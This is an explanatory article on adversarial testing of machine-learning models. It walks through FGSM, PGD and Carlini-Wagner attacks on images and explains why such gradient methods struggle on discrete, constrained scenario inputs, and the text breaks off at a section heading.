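# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks struggle on discrete and constrained scenario inputs

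## Adversarial testing and scenario inputs

Adversarial testing checks a machine-learning model by searching for inputs that it gets wrong. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model err without changing the correct answer. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, dates early cases to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to compute such inputs with gradients, and image classifiers soon became the usual test subject. The best-known methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, were developed on images.

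Many models take scenario inputs, which are structured descriptions of a situation, such as a loan application, a computer program, a traffic scene, or a position in a game. These inputs are made of discrete choices and quantities that must fit together. Gradient-based attacks built for images often struggle on them, for reasons that vary from one kind of input to the next.

Random testing, the obvious alternative to a deliberate search, misses rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

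### Models, losses and two kinds of gradient

Here, a model is a function whose parameters, or weights, are numbers adjusted during training and then fixed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes it as F(x) = y, where x is a list of numbers and y is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The model's output is the answer with the highest probability.

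The loss is a single number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the input. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, express the two problems in almost the same symbols:

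- Training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over the weights θ.
- Attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over the changes δ in an allowed set Δ.

Training uses the rate at which the loss changes with each *weight*, while an attack uses the rate at which it changes with each *input number*. From here on, "gradient" means the list of these input rates. If g is the gradient at x, a small change δ to x changes the loss by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. This estimate is good close to x but can be badly wrong further away.

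In a simple example, a test car follows another road user towards a traffic light, both moving at 10 metres a second and starting 20 metres apart. The road user can be a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and the light can be red or green. Here the test car is following a cyclist towards a red light, so the model should output "brake" rather than "carry on". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss rises by 0.01 for every extra metre of gap and falls by 0.02 for every extra metre a second of speed. Widening the gap to 22 metres and slowing both the car and the cyclist to 9 metres a second should then raise the loss by about 0.04.

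That works because gap and speed are already numbers. The road user and the light must be encoded, usually with one-hot encoding, which writes a category as a row of zeros with a single one. If the road users are ordered car, cyclist, pedestrian and the lights red, green, then a cyclist becomes (0, 1, 0) and a red light becomes (1, 0). The whole scenario is then (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 20, 10). Numbering the road users 1, 2 and 3 would take less room, but it would place a cyclist halfway between a car and a pedestrian, which has no meaning.

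### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker who may change anything can always produce an error by swapping in a different situation. Most studies therefore limit the size of the change, and Carlini and Wagner set out the three usual measures. The L0 distance counts how many numbers changed. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one number. A typical L-infinity limit for images lets every pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite this limit as an example of a simple and clear rule.

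Here is what the three measures make of some changes to the driving scenario:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from 20 to 21 metres | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclist becomes pedestrian | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Red light becomes green | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Gap from 20 to 25 metres, speed from 10 to 12 | 2 | 5.39 | 5 |

By L-infinity, one extra metre of gap is as large a change as turning a red light green. Measure the gap in kilometres instead and the extra metre shrinks to 0.001, while the light still counts as 1. None of this reflects anything about traffic. For inputs made of yes-or-no features Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest looking at L0 rather than L-infinity, and it is easy to see why: an L-infinity budget below 1 permits no flips at all, and a budget of 1 permits every flip at once. Even L0 needs a decision about what to count. The table counts encoded numbers, so that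 a new road user costs 2, but one could as well count fields and charge 1. (Carlini and Wagner face the same choice with colour images, and count a pixel once however many of its three colour values move.)

### The search, and what a failed search means

The general problem can now be put in one line. Given a scenario x with correct answer y, find the x′ that

maximises loss(θ, x′, y), subject to: x′ lies in the feasible set, the distance from x to x′ is at most ε, and the correct answer for x′ is still y.

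The feasible set is the set of all inputs that obey the physical, logical and format rules of the domain, and ε is the budget. For a plain image, the feasibility requirement excludes almost nothing, since any grid of legal brightness values is an image. Some studies instead look for the smallest change that causes an error. Others do not require the result to resemble an original input. For example, *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which generates driving scenarios to expose weaknesses in driving software, maximises the loss over the whole space of scenarios.

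Testers usually cannot solve this problem exactly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that trying every allowed change is possible in theory but normally takes too much computation, so testers settle for the best input their search finds. An attack that succeeds with an L2 change of 3 proves that the smallest harmful change is 3 or less, which puts an upper bound on the model's robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no smaller change works. A failed attack establishes neither bound, because there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or there may be thousands that the search could not reach.

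Attacks have often failed even though adversarial examples existed. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier network, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with better optimisation and succeeded on 100% of the images, which showed that the defence had blocked particular searches without removing the adversarial examples.

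Researchers have since built tests for the attacks themselves. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying a defended model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then running the original attack on the modified version. If the attack finds none, its failure on the real model is weak evidence of robustness. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) links four known failures to steps in the optimisation process and identifies two more, which affected many popular attack implementations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds a standard protocol for comparing implementations, because a flawed attack can invalidate any robustness guarantee based on it. These papers all address robustness to small bounded changes, which Rando and colleagues call a "toy" problem and judge largely unsolved. Gradient attacks have more ways to fail on scenario inputs,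 so a failed attack there should count as even weaker evidence of robustness.

An attacker's ability to use gradients also depends on how much of the system they can see. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture, and can therefore compute its gradient wherever one exists. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. Gray-box access falls in between. A black-box attacker can still use gradients indirectly, by estimating them from many queries or by attacking a surrogate, a simpler differentiable model that stands in for the target. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues treat white-box testing as the stricter standard, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. But white-box access doesn't make the gradient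 any more useful on discrete or constrained inputs.

### Four restrictions on a scenario

Some scenario inputs can take only discrete values, such as the color of a traffic light or the number of vehicles in a scene. A gradient step almost always lands between the allowed values, so someone then has to round the result.

**Physical limits.** A gap cannot be negative, and a test can enforce that by raising any negative value to zero. Other limits depend on the rest of the scenario. A cyclist can ride at a brisk ten metres a second, but only a sprinter can run that fast. If an attack changes the cyclist into a pedestrian and leaves the speed alone, the result can be repaired by slowing the pedestrian down or by restoring the cyclist. Projection replaces an invalid input with the nearest valid one, and which repair is nearest depends on the units in which the test measures speed. Do and colleagues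 also list a limit unrelated to roads, that the simulator must be able to run the scenario.

Logical rules can link the fields of a scenario. Suppose a record stores a gap of 20 metres, a speed of 10 metres per second, and a time gap of 2 seconds, which is the gap divided by the speed. If the gap widens to 22 metres at the same speed, the time gap has to become 2.2 seconds. An attack that changes each number separately will break this rule except by chance. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives a financial equivalent in which total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty et al., 2025) writes such rules as g(x) ≤ b, where g is a list of differentiable functions of the input and b is a list of limits. This form is general enough to force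 a number to be 0 or 1, through the rule x(1 − x) = 0. But the rule permits nothing between 0 and 1, so small steps can't get from one to the other without breaking it.

An adversarial change to an input must leave the correct answer unchanged. If a test turns a traffic light green, the model may switch from "brake" to "carry on". A careless test would record this as an error because the stored label is still "brake", even though the model is right and the label is out of date. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where changing an applicant from employed to unemployed alters a single field but may well make rejection the correct decision. With images, keeping the change small is usually enough to preserve the correct answer. In a scenario, changing one field can reverse it, while a large change may not affect it. For instance, a malware author can rewrite as much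 of a program as they like, and it is still malware as long as it does its damage.

Studies differ in how many of these restrictions they enforce. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) alters only the traffic features that an attacker directly controls, which is stricter than an ordinary image attack. According to the paper, the method still allows fractional packet counts and byte totals that don't match average packet lengths, and it does not check whether the altered traffic remains malicious.

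These gaps directly affect the main reported metric, the attack success rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues define it as the share of generated examples that the model gets wrong. Nishad and colleagues count a success only if the input also obeys the rules. If 80 of 100 attempts fool the model but only 30 do so with a valid record, the success rate is 80% by the first definition and 30% by the second. Even the stricter definition can count too many successes, since a record may satisfy every rule in g and still have a different correct answer from the original.

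### Discrete inputs and discontinuous models

People often say that gradients fail "because the problem is discrete", and this runs together two separate difficulties.

One problem lies in the input. A neural network that takes a one-hot scenario can be smooth and have an informative gradient at (0, 1, 0), the encoding for a cyclist. But following that gradient might give (0.1, 0.8, 0.2), which describes no road user, and rounding to the nearest category gives the cyclist again, leaving the scenario unchanged. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, note that adding a perturbation to an input assumes that addition is meaningful for that input, which is not true of text.

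The other difficulty lies in the model or the simulator. If a fixed rule, "brake if the gap is under 25 metres", replaces the network and the gap can take any value, the input is continuous. But the gradient at 20 metres is exactly zero because a slightly longer gap changes nothing, even though at 25 metres the car would stop braking and continue towards a red light. The output of a simulator that reports only "crash" or "no crash" is also flat almost everywhere, with a sudden jump between the two results. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe a related effect called gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients so that attacks fail although the adversarial examples remain. Attackers have overcome it by querying the model as a black box or by choosing a different loss.

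Discrete inputs and models whose outputs jump require different fixes. For a discrete input, one can try a relaxation, which allows intermediate values during the gradient-based search and then converts the result back to a discrete choice. For a model whose output jumps, one can use a differentiable surrogate or black-box search, which uses only the system's outputs. A decision tree that scores loan applications has both problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

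### The inputs examined here

The cases run from the setting where gradient attacks work best to those where gradients are least useful, and each has a different main obstacle. Images come first because they show what the attacks need. Rounded pixels and decision trees remove the informative gradient. Loan and network records add rules between fields, which researchers can write down and check. With program features, the question is whether an attacker can change one number without disturbing others, since the program must still run. The last cases, words and tokens, are almost purely discrete choices.

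Traffic scenes combine discrete choices with continuous motion, and they can be used to compare gradients through a simplified simulator with gradient-free searches. Aircraft encounters and games come last because the tester often controls a sequence of actions instead of a list of numbers, and every action must be legal.

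## How FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack work on images

Gradient attacks on images all compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, then adjust the values to make the model err. They differ in the loss they use, the number of steps they take, and how they keep the result a valid image.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and chose a wrong label l for the model to output. They then looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

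minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to: f(x + r) = l, and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the change. An optimiser can do little with the condition f(x + r) = l, because it is either true or false and gives no hint of getting closer. So they replaced it with a loss that falls gradually as the model approaches the answer l:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

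This loss measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's chosen answer, so the attack lowers it. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer instead raises the loss on the correct one. The number c controls how heavily the attack penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the image barely changes and the model's answer stays the same, while if c is too low, the model errs but the image changes more than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the image closest to the original that the model labels l.

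The optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. The version used accepts upper and lower limits on each variable, which keep every pixel within its valid range. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no higher local minima), but a neural network's loss is not, so the answer is approximate.

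Szegedy's group also tried randomly sampling images near the original. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), this worked poorly because adversarial images are sparse among nearby images. The group noticed that an image built to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training data. This property, called transfer, makes attacks through a surrogate model possible.

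### FGSM: one step in the direction of the sign

L-BFGS needs a long optimisation for every image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes an explanation for why such small changes work, which led to an attack that needs much less computation.

They began with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Call the total the activation, w·x. Adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the activation. Suppose the attacker may move each input by at most ε. The largest increase comes from raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the activation grows by

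ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, while the total effect grows with n.

A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. In the network that Goodfellow and colleagues used for their best-known demonstration, the smallest bit of an 8-bit image has a size of 0.007. If ε is set to that value and the average weight is 0.001, the activation moves by about 1.05. In a two-class model where the activation is the logarithm of the odds, this cuts the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 34%. With the same ε and average weight but only 20 inputs, the activation moves by 0.00014 and the probability falls from 60% to 59.997%.

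A scenario with twenty fields therefore lacks one of the main things that make images easy to attack. (It isn't safe on that account. Models with few inputs often have larger weights, and an attacker may be free to make larger changes. But thousands of invisible nudges can't add up to an error if there are only twenty places to nudge.)

The same arithmetic explains why random sampling did so badly. When each pixel goes up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical total is ε × m × √n, or about 0.003 for the image above, nearly 400 times smaller than the total from following the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. After they trained a network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel, their attack still fooled it 86.2% of the time.

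A neural network is not linear, but its gradient describes the linear function that fits it best at one point. The fast gradient sign method puts the gradient in the place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and sign replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. FGSM takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Because it uses only the sign of each entry, a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

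In 2014, FGSM with ε = 0.25 fooled a softmax classifier (a single linear layer that outputs probabilities) on 99.9% of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It fooled a maxout network, a deeper model built from linear pieces, on 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read the digits after a change of a quarter of the full pixel range, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. Both models were undefended. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images into the training data, a practice called adversarial training, the maxout network's error rate on such images dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%.

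Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. They computed every point at which the network switches from one piece to the next along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, whereas a strict reading of the linear explanation would put both ends on the same piece. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients further along the line by more than 250% on average.

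By contrast, Carlini and Wagner had found that the model's raw score for the target label rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The studies used different networks and attacks, but both findings could hold for the same network, because a gradient has thousands of entries and most of them can change a lot while the slope along one particular line stays fairly steady. Either way, the gradient at the starting point is a rough guide, and recomputing it after moving helps the attacker.

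### Many small steps: PGD

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues did this by breaking the single FGSM step into several smaller ones. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general form of the idea. With an L-infinity limit of ε and a step size of α, it repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Return any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.

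Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with a limit of ε = 0.03 and a step size of α = 0.01. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. This L-infinity projection takes one line of code because each pixel's permitted range doesn't depend on any other pixel. For an L2 limit, PGD divides the gradient by its length so that each step covers a fixed distance, and it scales down the whole change if its length exceeds the limit.

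Repeating the FGSM step matters most when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner compared the methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. FGSM and its repeated version both succeeded on every image when any wrong label was acceptable, but when the target was a wrong label chosen at random, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images and the repeated version on 99%.

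### The Carlini-Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner returned to the original problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, and tested each part of the optimisation separately. Their L2 attack has four parts.

**The loss.** A classifier computes a raw score for every label, called a logit, and a final function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Most earlier attacks used a loss based on the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses and chose one based on the logits, which they write as Z:

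f(x′) = max( (largest Z(x′)ᵢ among the other labels) − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify an image of a 7 as "1". The logit is 9 for "7", 4 for "1", and below 4 for every other digit. Then f is 5, the difference between the top two logits. When f reaches zero, "1" is tied for the highest logit. The setting κ (kappa) controls how far past that point the optimiser goes. At κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used in their main tests, going further does not reduce f. A higher κ produces errors that the model makes with more confidence.

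Carlini and Wagner report that the choice of loss changed the quality of the results by up to a factor of three. The worst loss was cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly recommended. Near the original image, the probability of the target label is almost zero and barely changes as the image changes. The average gradient there was about a millionth, compared with about a half at the nearest adversarial example. An attack with such a loss therefore needs a very large c, the weight on the loss, to make any progress at first. As the gradient grows, the same c makes the attack reduce the loss too aggressively, with too little regard for the size of the change.

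**The pixel range.** A pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can confuse optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Building the clipping into the loss creates flat regions where a pixel that has overshot gets no signal to come back. Carlini and Wagner instead gave each pixel a new variable w and set

pixel value = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so (tanh(w) + 1)/2 is a valid pixel value for any w. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, and w = 2 gives about 0.98. The optimiser can therefore change w freely without having to enforce the pixel limits. For the better losses, this change of variable made less difference than the choice of loss did.

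**The combined objective.** The attack then searches for the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

The left-hand term is the squared L2 distance from the original image, and the right-hand term is the margin still to overcome. The constant c multiplies the margin, rather than the distance as in the L-BFGS attack, so a high c now favours success over closeness. The attack uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Because the search can get stuck, the attack also starts from several random points near the original image.

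On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 optimiser steps, which required up to 200,000 gradient computations, compared with one for FGSM. Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

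Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of changed pixels, called the L0 distance, because this count moves in whole steps and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts by running their L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then multiplies each pixel's gradient by the amount that pixel changed, which estimates how much the pixel contributed. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freezes it, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then uses the result of the last successful run. On ImageNet, the L0 attack changed an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels to reach a randomly chosen label.

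The L0 attack tries to change as few pixels as possible, as a tester would like to do with scenario fields, but only its choice of which pixels to change is discrete. Each chosen pixel can still take any value between 0 and 1, and the L2 attack used within the L0 attack depends on that continuous range. Stored pixels are limited to 256 brightness levels, so Carlini and Wagner rounded the values at the end and, where rounding spoiled the attack, adjusted pixels one at a time.

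Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack penalises every pixel change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success. On ImageNet, it could make a classifier output any chosen label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their L0 and L2 attacks needed changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier methods did.

### Why defensive distillation seemed to work

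These attacks became well known because they overturned defensive distillation, which had stopped nearly all earlier attacks by weakening the gradient signal.

Distillation trains the network with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every logit before softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If one label's logit is 5 higher than another's, the lower label gets a probability of about 0.7% at T = 1. At T = 100, the logits have to be 500 apart to give the same probability, and training pushes the network to produce that gap. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

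After training, the defender sets T back to 1. A gap of 500 now gives the lower label a probability of around 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use can't represent anything that small, so the computer stores both the probability and the gradient as zero. FGSM takes the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, and returns the original image.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that small changes could make an older attack work against distillation. The attack changes a few pixels at a time, and distillation had cut its success rate to 0.45%. They made it use the output probabilities, divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, and simplified its rule for picking pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network.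 Dividing the logits did not make FGSM effective against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

The full Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't need this repair. Its loss uses the difference between two logits, without the softmax, so logits that are a hundred times larger produce a larger gradient instead of a vanishing one. The search for c compensates for the difference in scale. On MNIST, the only protection distillation gave was to raise the average L2 change that the attack needed for a random target label from 1.76 to 2.2.

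### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradients being unusable to an attacker. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially, within the attack limits set in each defence's own paper.

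Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences spoil the gradient. Some defences insert an operation with no useful derivative, such as image compression, and an attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others add randomness. One such defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step and cut the accuracy to zero. A third group passes the image through a very long computation, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large. A change of variables can help the attacker with these defences, much as tanh helps the Carlini-Wagner attack handle the pixel range.

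Aleksander Mądry and colleagues developed one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, a stronger form of adversarial training that generates new PGD examples throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the defended model kept 47% accuracy when attacks could change every pixel value by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the level Mądry's team had claimed.

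Their paper also lists symptoms of a search that has failed for lack of a good gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.

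Most of these apply directly to scenarios, but the last needs care. If an unlimited attack on images succeeds less than 100% of the time, its search must be poor. An attack on a scenario can also fail because no adversarial example exists that follows the domain's rules and keeps the correct answer the same.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A study from June 2026 shows the same symptoms in networks that contain no rounding, no added randomness at test time and no unusual architecture. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers in two ways. Ordinary supervised training tells the network the correct label for every image. In the reinforcement-learning version, the network guesses a label and earns a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Half of the time the training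 procedure replaces the guess with a label chosen at random, to encourage exploration. The experiments covered three datasets and three network designs. These are the accuracies of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, L2 limit 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD with sign steps, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
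| Strengthened PGD from AutoAttack | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack (no gradient) | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| Adversarial images made on the supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

Judged by L2 PGD alone, reinforcement learning made the network eleven times as accurate under attack. The other tests make nearly all of that advantage disappear. (They don't share one budget. The paper gives AutoAttack's limit as 7.0 without naming the distance, and the supervised network did better against it than against plain PGD, so the comparison that counts is between the two columns.)

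Zou and colleagues traced the result to the gradient. They measured how closely the gradient's direction at each PGD step matched its direction at the previous step, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was about 0.8 for the supervised network and about −0.2 for the other. Since every L2 step has the same length, opposing steps undo one another. The other network's gradients were also smaller, with a length of about 0.1 compared with 0.6 for the supervised network, so each step gained less.

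An evaluator could have suspected this from the L2 results alone. Raising the limit from 1.0 to 7.0 cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy only from 70% to 56%, even though a limit of 7.0, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, lets each colour value move by about 32 of its 255 steps, four times the usual limit. In one experiment, images made with the reinforcement-learning network's own gradient left its accuracy at 48.84%, while images made on the supervised network reduced it to 8.29%.

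Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial examples still exist and that the training only makes them harder to find. But they argue that it helps when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 36.27% accuracy under AutoAttack's strengthened PGD, against 24.87% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the combination did slightly worse, at 17.95% against 19.02%. Training also took about 300 minutes instead of 20. The case for it as a defence is therefore mixed, but the study is good evidence that a smooth network with ordinary continuous inputs can still mislead a standard gradient attack.

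### How researchers test image models now

PGD remains the default in many evaluations, according to Zou and colleagues. The usual stronger test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. Two are versions of PGD that need no hand-tuned step size. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other aims at specific wrong labels. The third attack searches for the nearest point where the model's answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and checks the output, without using a gradient. It guards against the failures described above, because hiding the gradient gives a model no protection against it.

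A fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every defence, so Athalye and colleagues also ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They also recommend scoring each image by the model's worst result under any attack. Suppose one attack fools a model on 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Reporting either attack alone gives 50% accuracy, while scoring image by image gives 0%.

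### Five conditions behind the attacks

The FGSM formula isn't specific to pixels, so a tester can apply it to the earlier driving scenario, encoded as (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 20, 10). With ε = 0.25 and gradient signs made up for illustration, the result might be (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 20.25, 9.75). Rounding the category values to 0 or 1 restores the original cyclist and red light, so the attack only widens the gap by 25 centimetres and slightly lowers the speed.

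The arithmetic was correct, but the scenario lacks five properties of images that the algorithms rely on.

1. **An informative gradient.** Every one of these attacks takes its direction from the gradient. If the gradient is zero, FGSM returns the input unchanged, as it did on distilled networks. If it keeps reversing, PGD cancels its own progress.

2. **Meaningful small steps.** PGD can add 0.01 to a pixel again and again because a slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel, and the loss responds a little each time. A cyclist can't become slightly more of a pedestrian. FGSM also needs a great many inputs that can each take such a step, since its effect grows with ε × m × n.

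3. **Easily enforced constraints.** Clipping and the tanh substitution both deal with one pixel at a time. Neither can enforce a rule that links several fields, such as the one for the time gap.

4. **A real input behind the numbers.** Any grid of values between 0 and 1 becomes, after rounding, a picture that somebody could save and send to the classifier. A list of measurements taken from a computer program offers no such guarantee. Each number may look reasonable although no working program has that combination.

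5. **An unchanged correct answer.** None of the algorithms checks what the right answer is. FGSM and PGD assume that it survives any change within ε, and the Carlini-Wagner attack assumes that the smallest successful change will preserve it. With photographs and small budgets a person can usually confirm this at a glance. In the driving scenario, turning the light green is a small change that reverses the correct answer.

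## Rounded pixels and decision trees, where gradients vanish

Rounding and decision trees violate the first of the five conditions, an informative gradient. Like the fixed braking rule described earlier, both have a gradient of zero except at sudden jumps, even though an adversarial example may lie just across the nearest jump.

### When saving the image undoes the attack

An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The classifier's software rescales these values, usually to between 0 and 1, before passing them to the network. Most attacks change the rescaled values, so an attacker who wants to send the picture to a real system has to convert them back to whole numbers. If the attack raised a value from 120 to the equivalent of 120.4, the conversion rounds it back to 120.

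Rounding most affects attacks that look for the smallest change. A colour image 299 pixels square contains 268,203 numbers. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly over all of them, moves each by 0.49 of a level, so rounding would restore the original image exactly. Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with ε = 0.1, which moves every value by about 25 levels, but that they could not ignore it for their own much smaller changes. They corrected for it with a greedy search that adjusts one pixel at a time, which they report never failed, and they count successes only after rounding.

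Few other researchers took the same care. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, analysed 35 published methods and found that 34 search among continuous values and 29 make no allowance for rounding. They then ran 20 public tools at their default settings and measured success before and after converting the images to whole numbers. Fourteen tools lost successes, and eight of those lost more than half. These are some of the results:

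| Tool | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Repeated FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| Boundary Attack (uses only the model's label) | 100% | 28% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 10% |
| MIPVerify (a verification tool) | 42% | 0% |

The tools ran on different models and images, so the rows don't rank them against one another.

The 10% figure comes from the Carlini-Wagner tool at its default settings, which leave out the greedy search, so it doesn't contradict the repair's perfect record. Bu and colleagues also obtained a version from Carlini that includes the search, and it succeeded on 100% of MNIST images after rounding. Without the search, the attack succeeded on 88% when any wrong label counted and 75% when it had to produce a chosen one. The repaired version handled only MNIST, so the claim remains unchecked on ImageNet,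 where the unrepaired L-infinity attack had success rates of 68% and 24% in the same two cases. Raising κ, the setting that pushes the image further past the point of error, also helps some L2 attacks survive rounding, but it requires a larger change to the image.

FGSM needs only a different ε to avoid the loss from rounding. The default in these tests was ε = 0.3, or 76.5 pixel levels, which left pixels halfway between whole numbers. When Bu and colleagues changed ε to 76/255, the loss disappeared, because FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, which the tester chooses. The Carlini-Wagner optimiser picks a different amount for each pixel, and no setting makes all of those amounts whole numbers.

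Foolbox, a software package of attacks, follows repeated FGSM with a binary search between the original image and the adversarial one to make the change as small as possible. With that search, rounding undid 90% of the attack's successes, compared with none without it. The search stops just past the point where the model's answer changes, so rounding can easily move the image back across it.

### Searching among whole numbers

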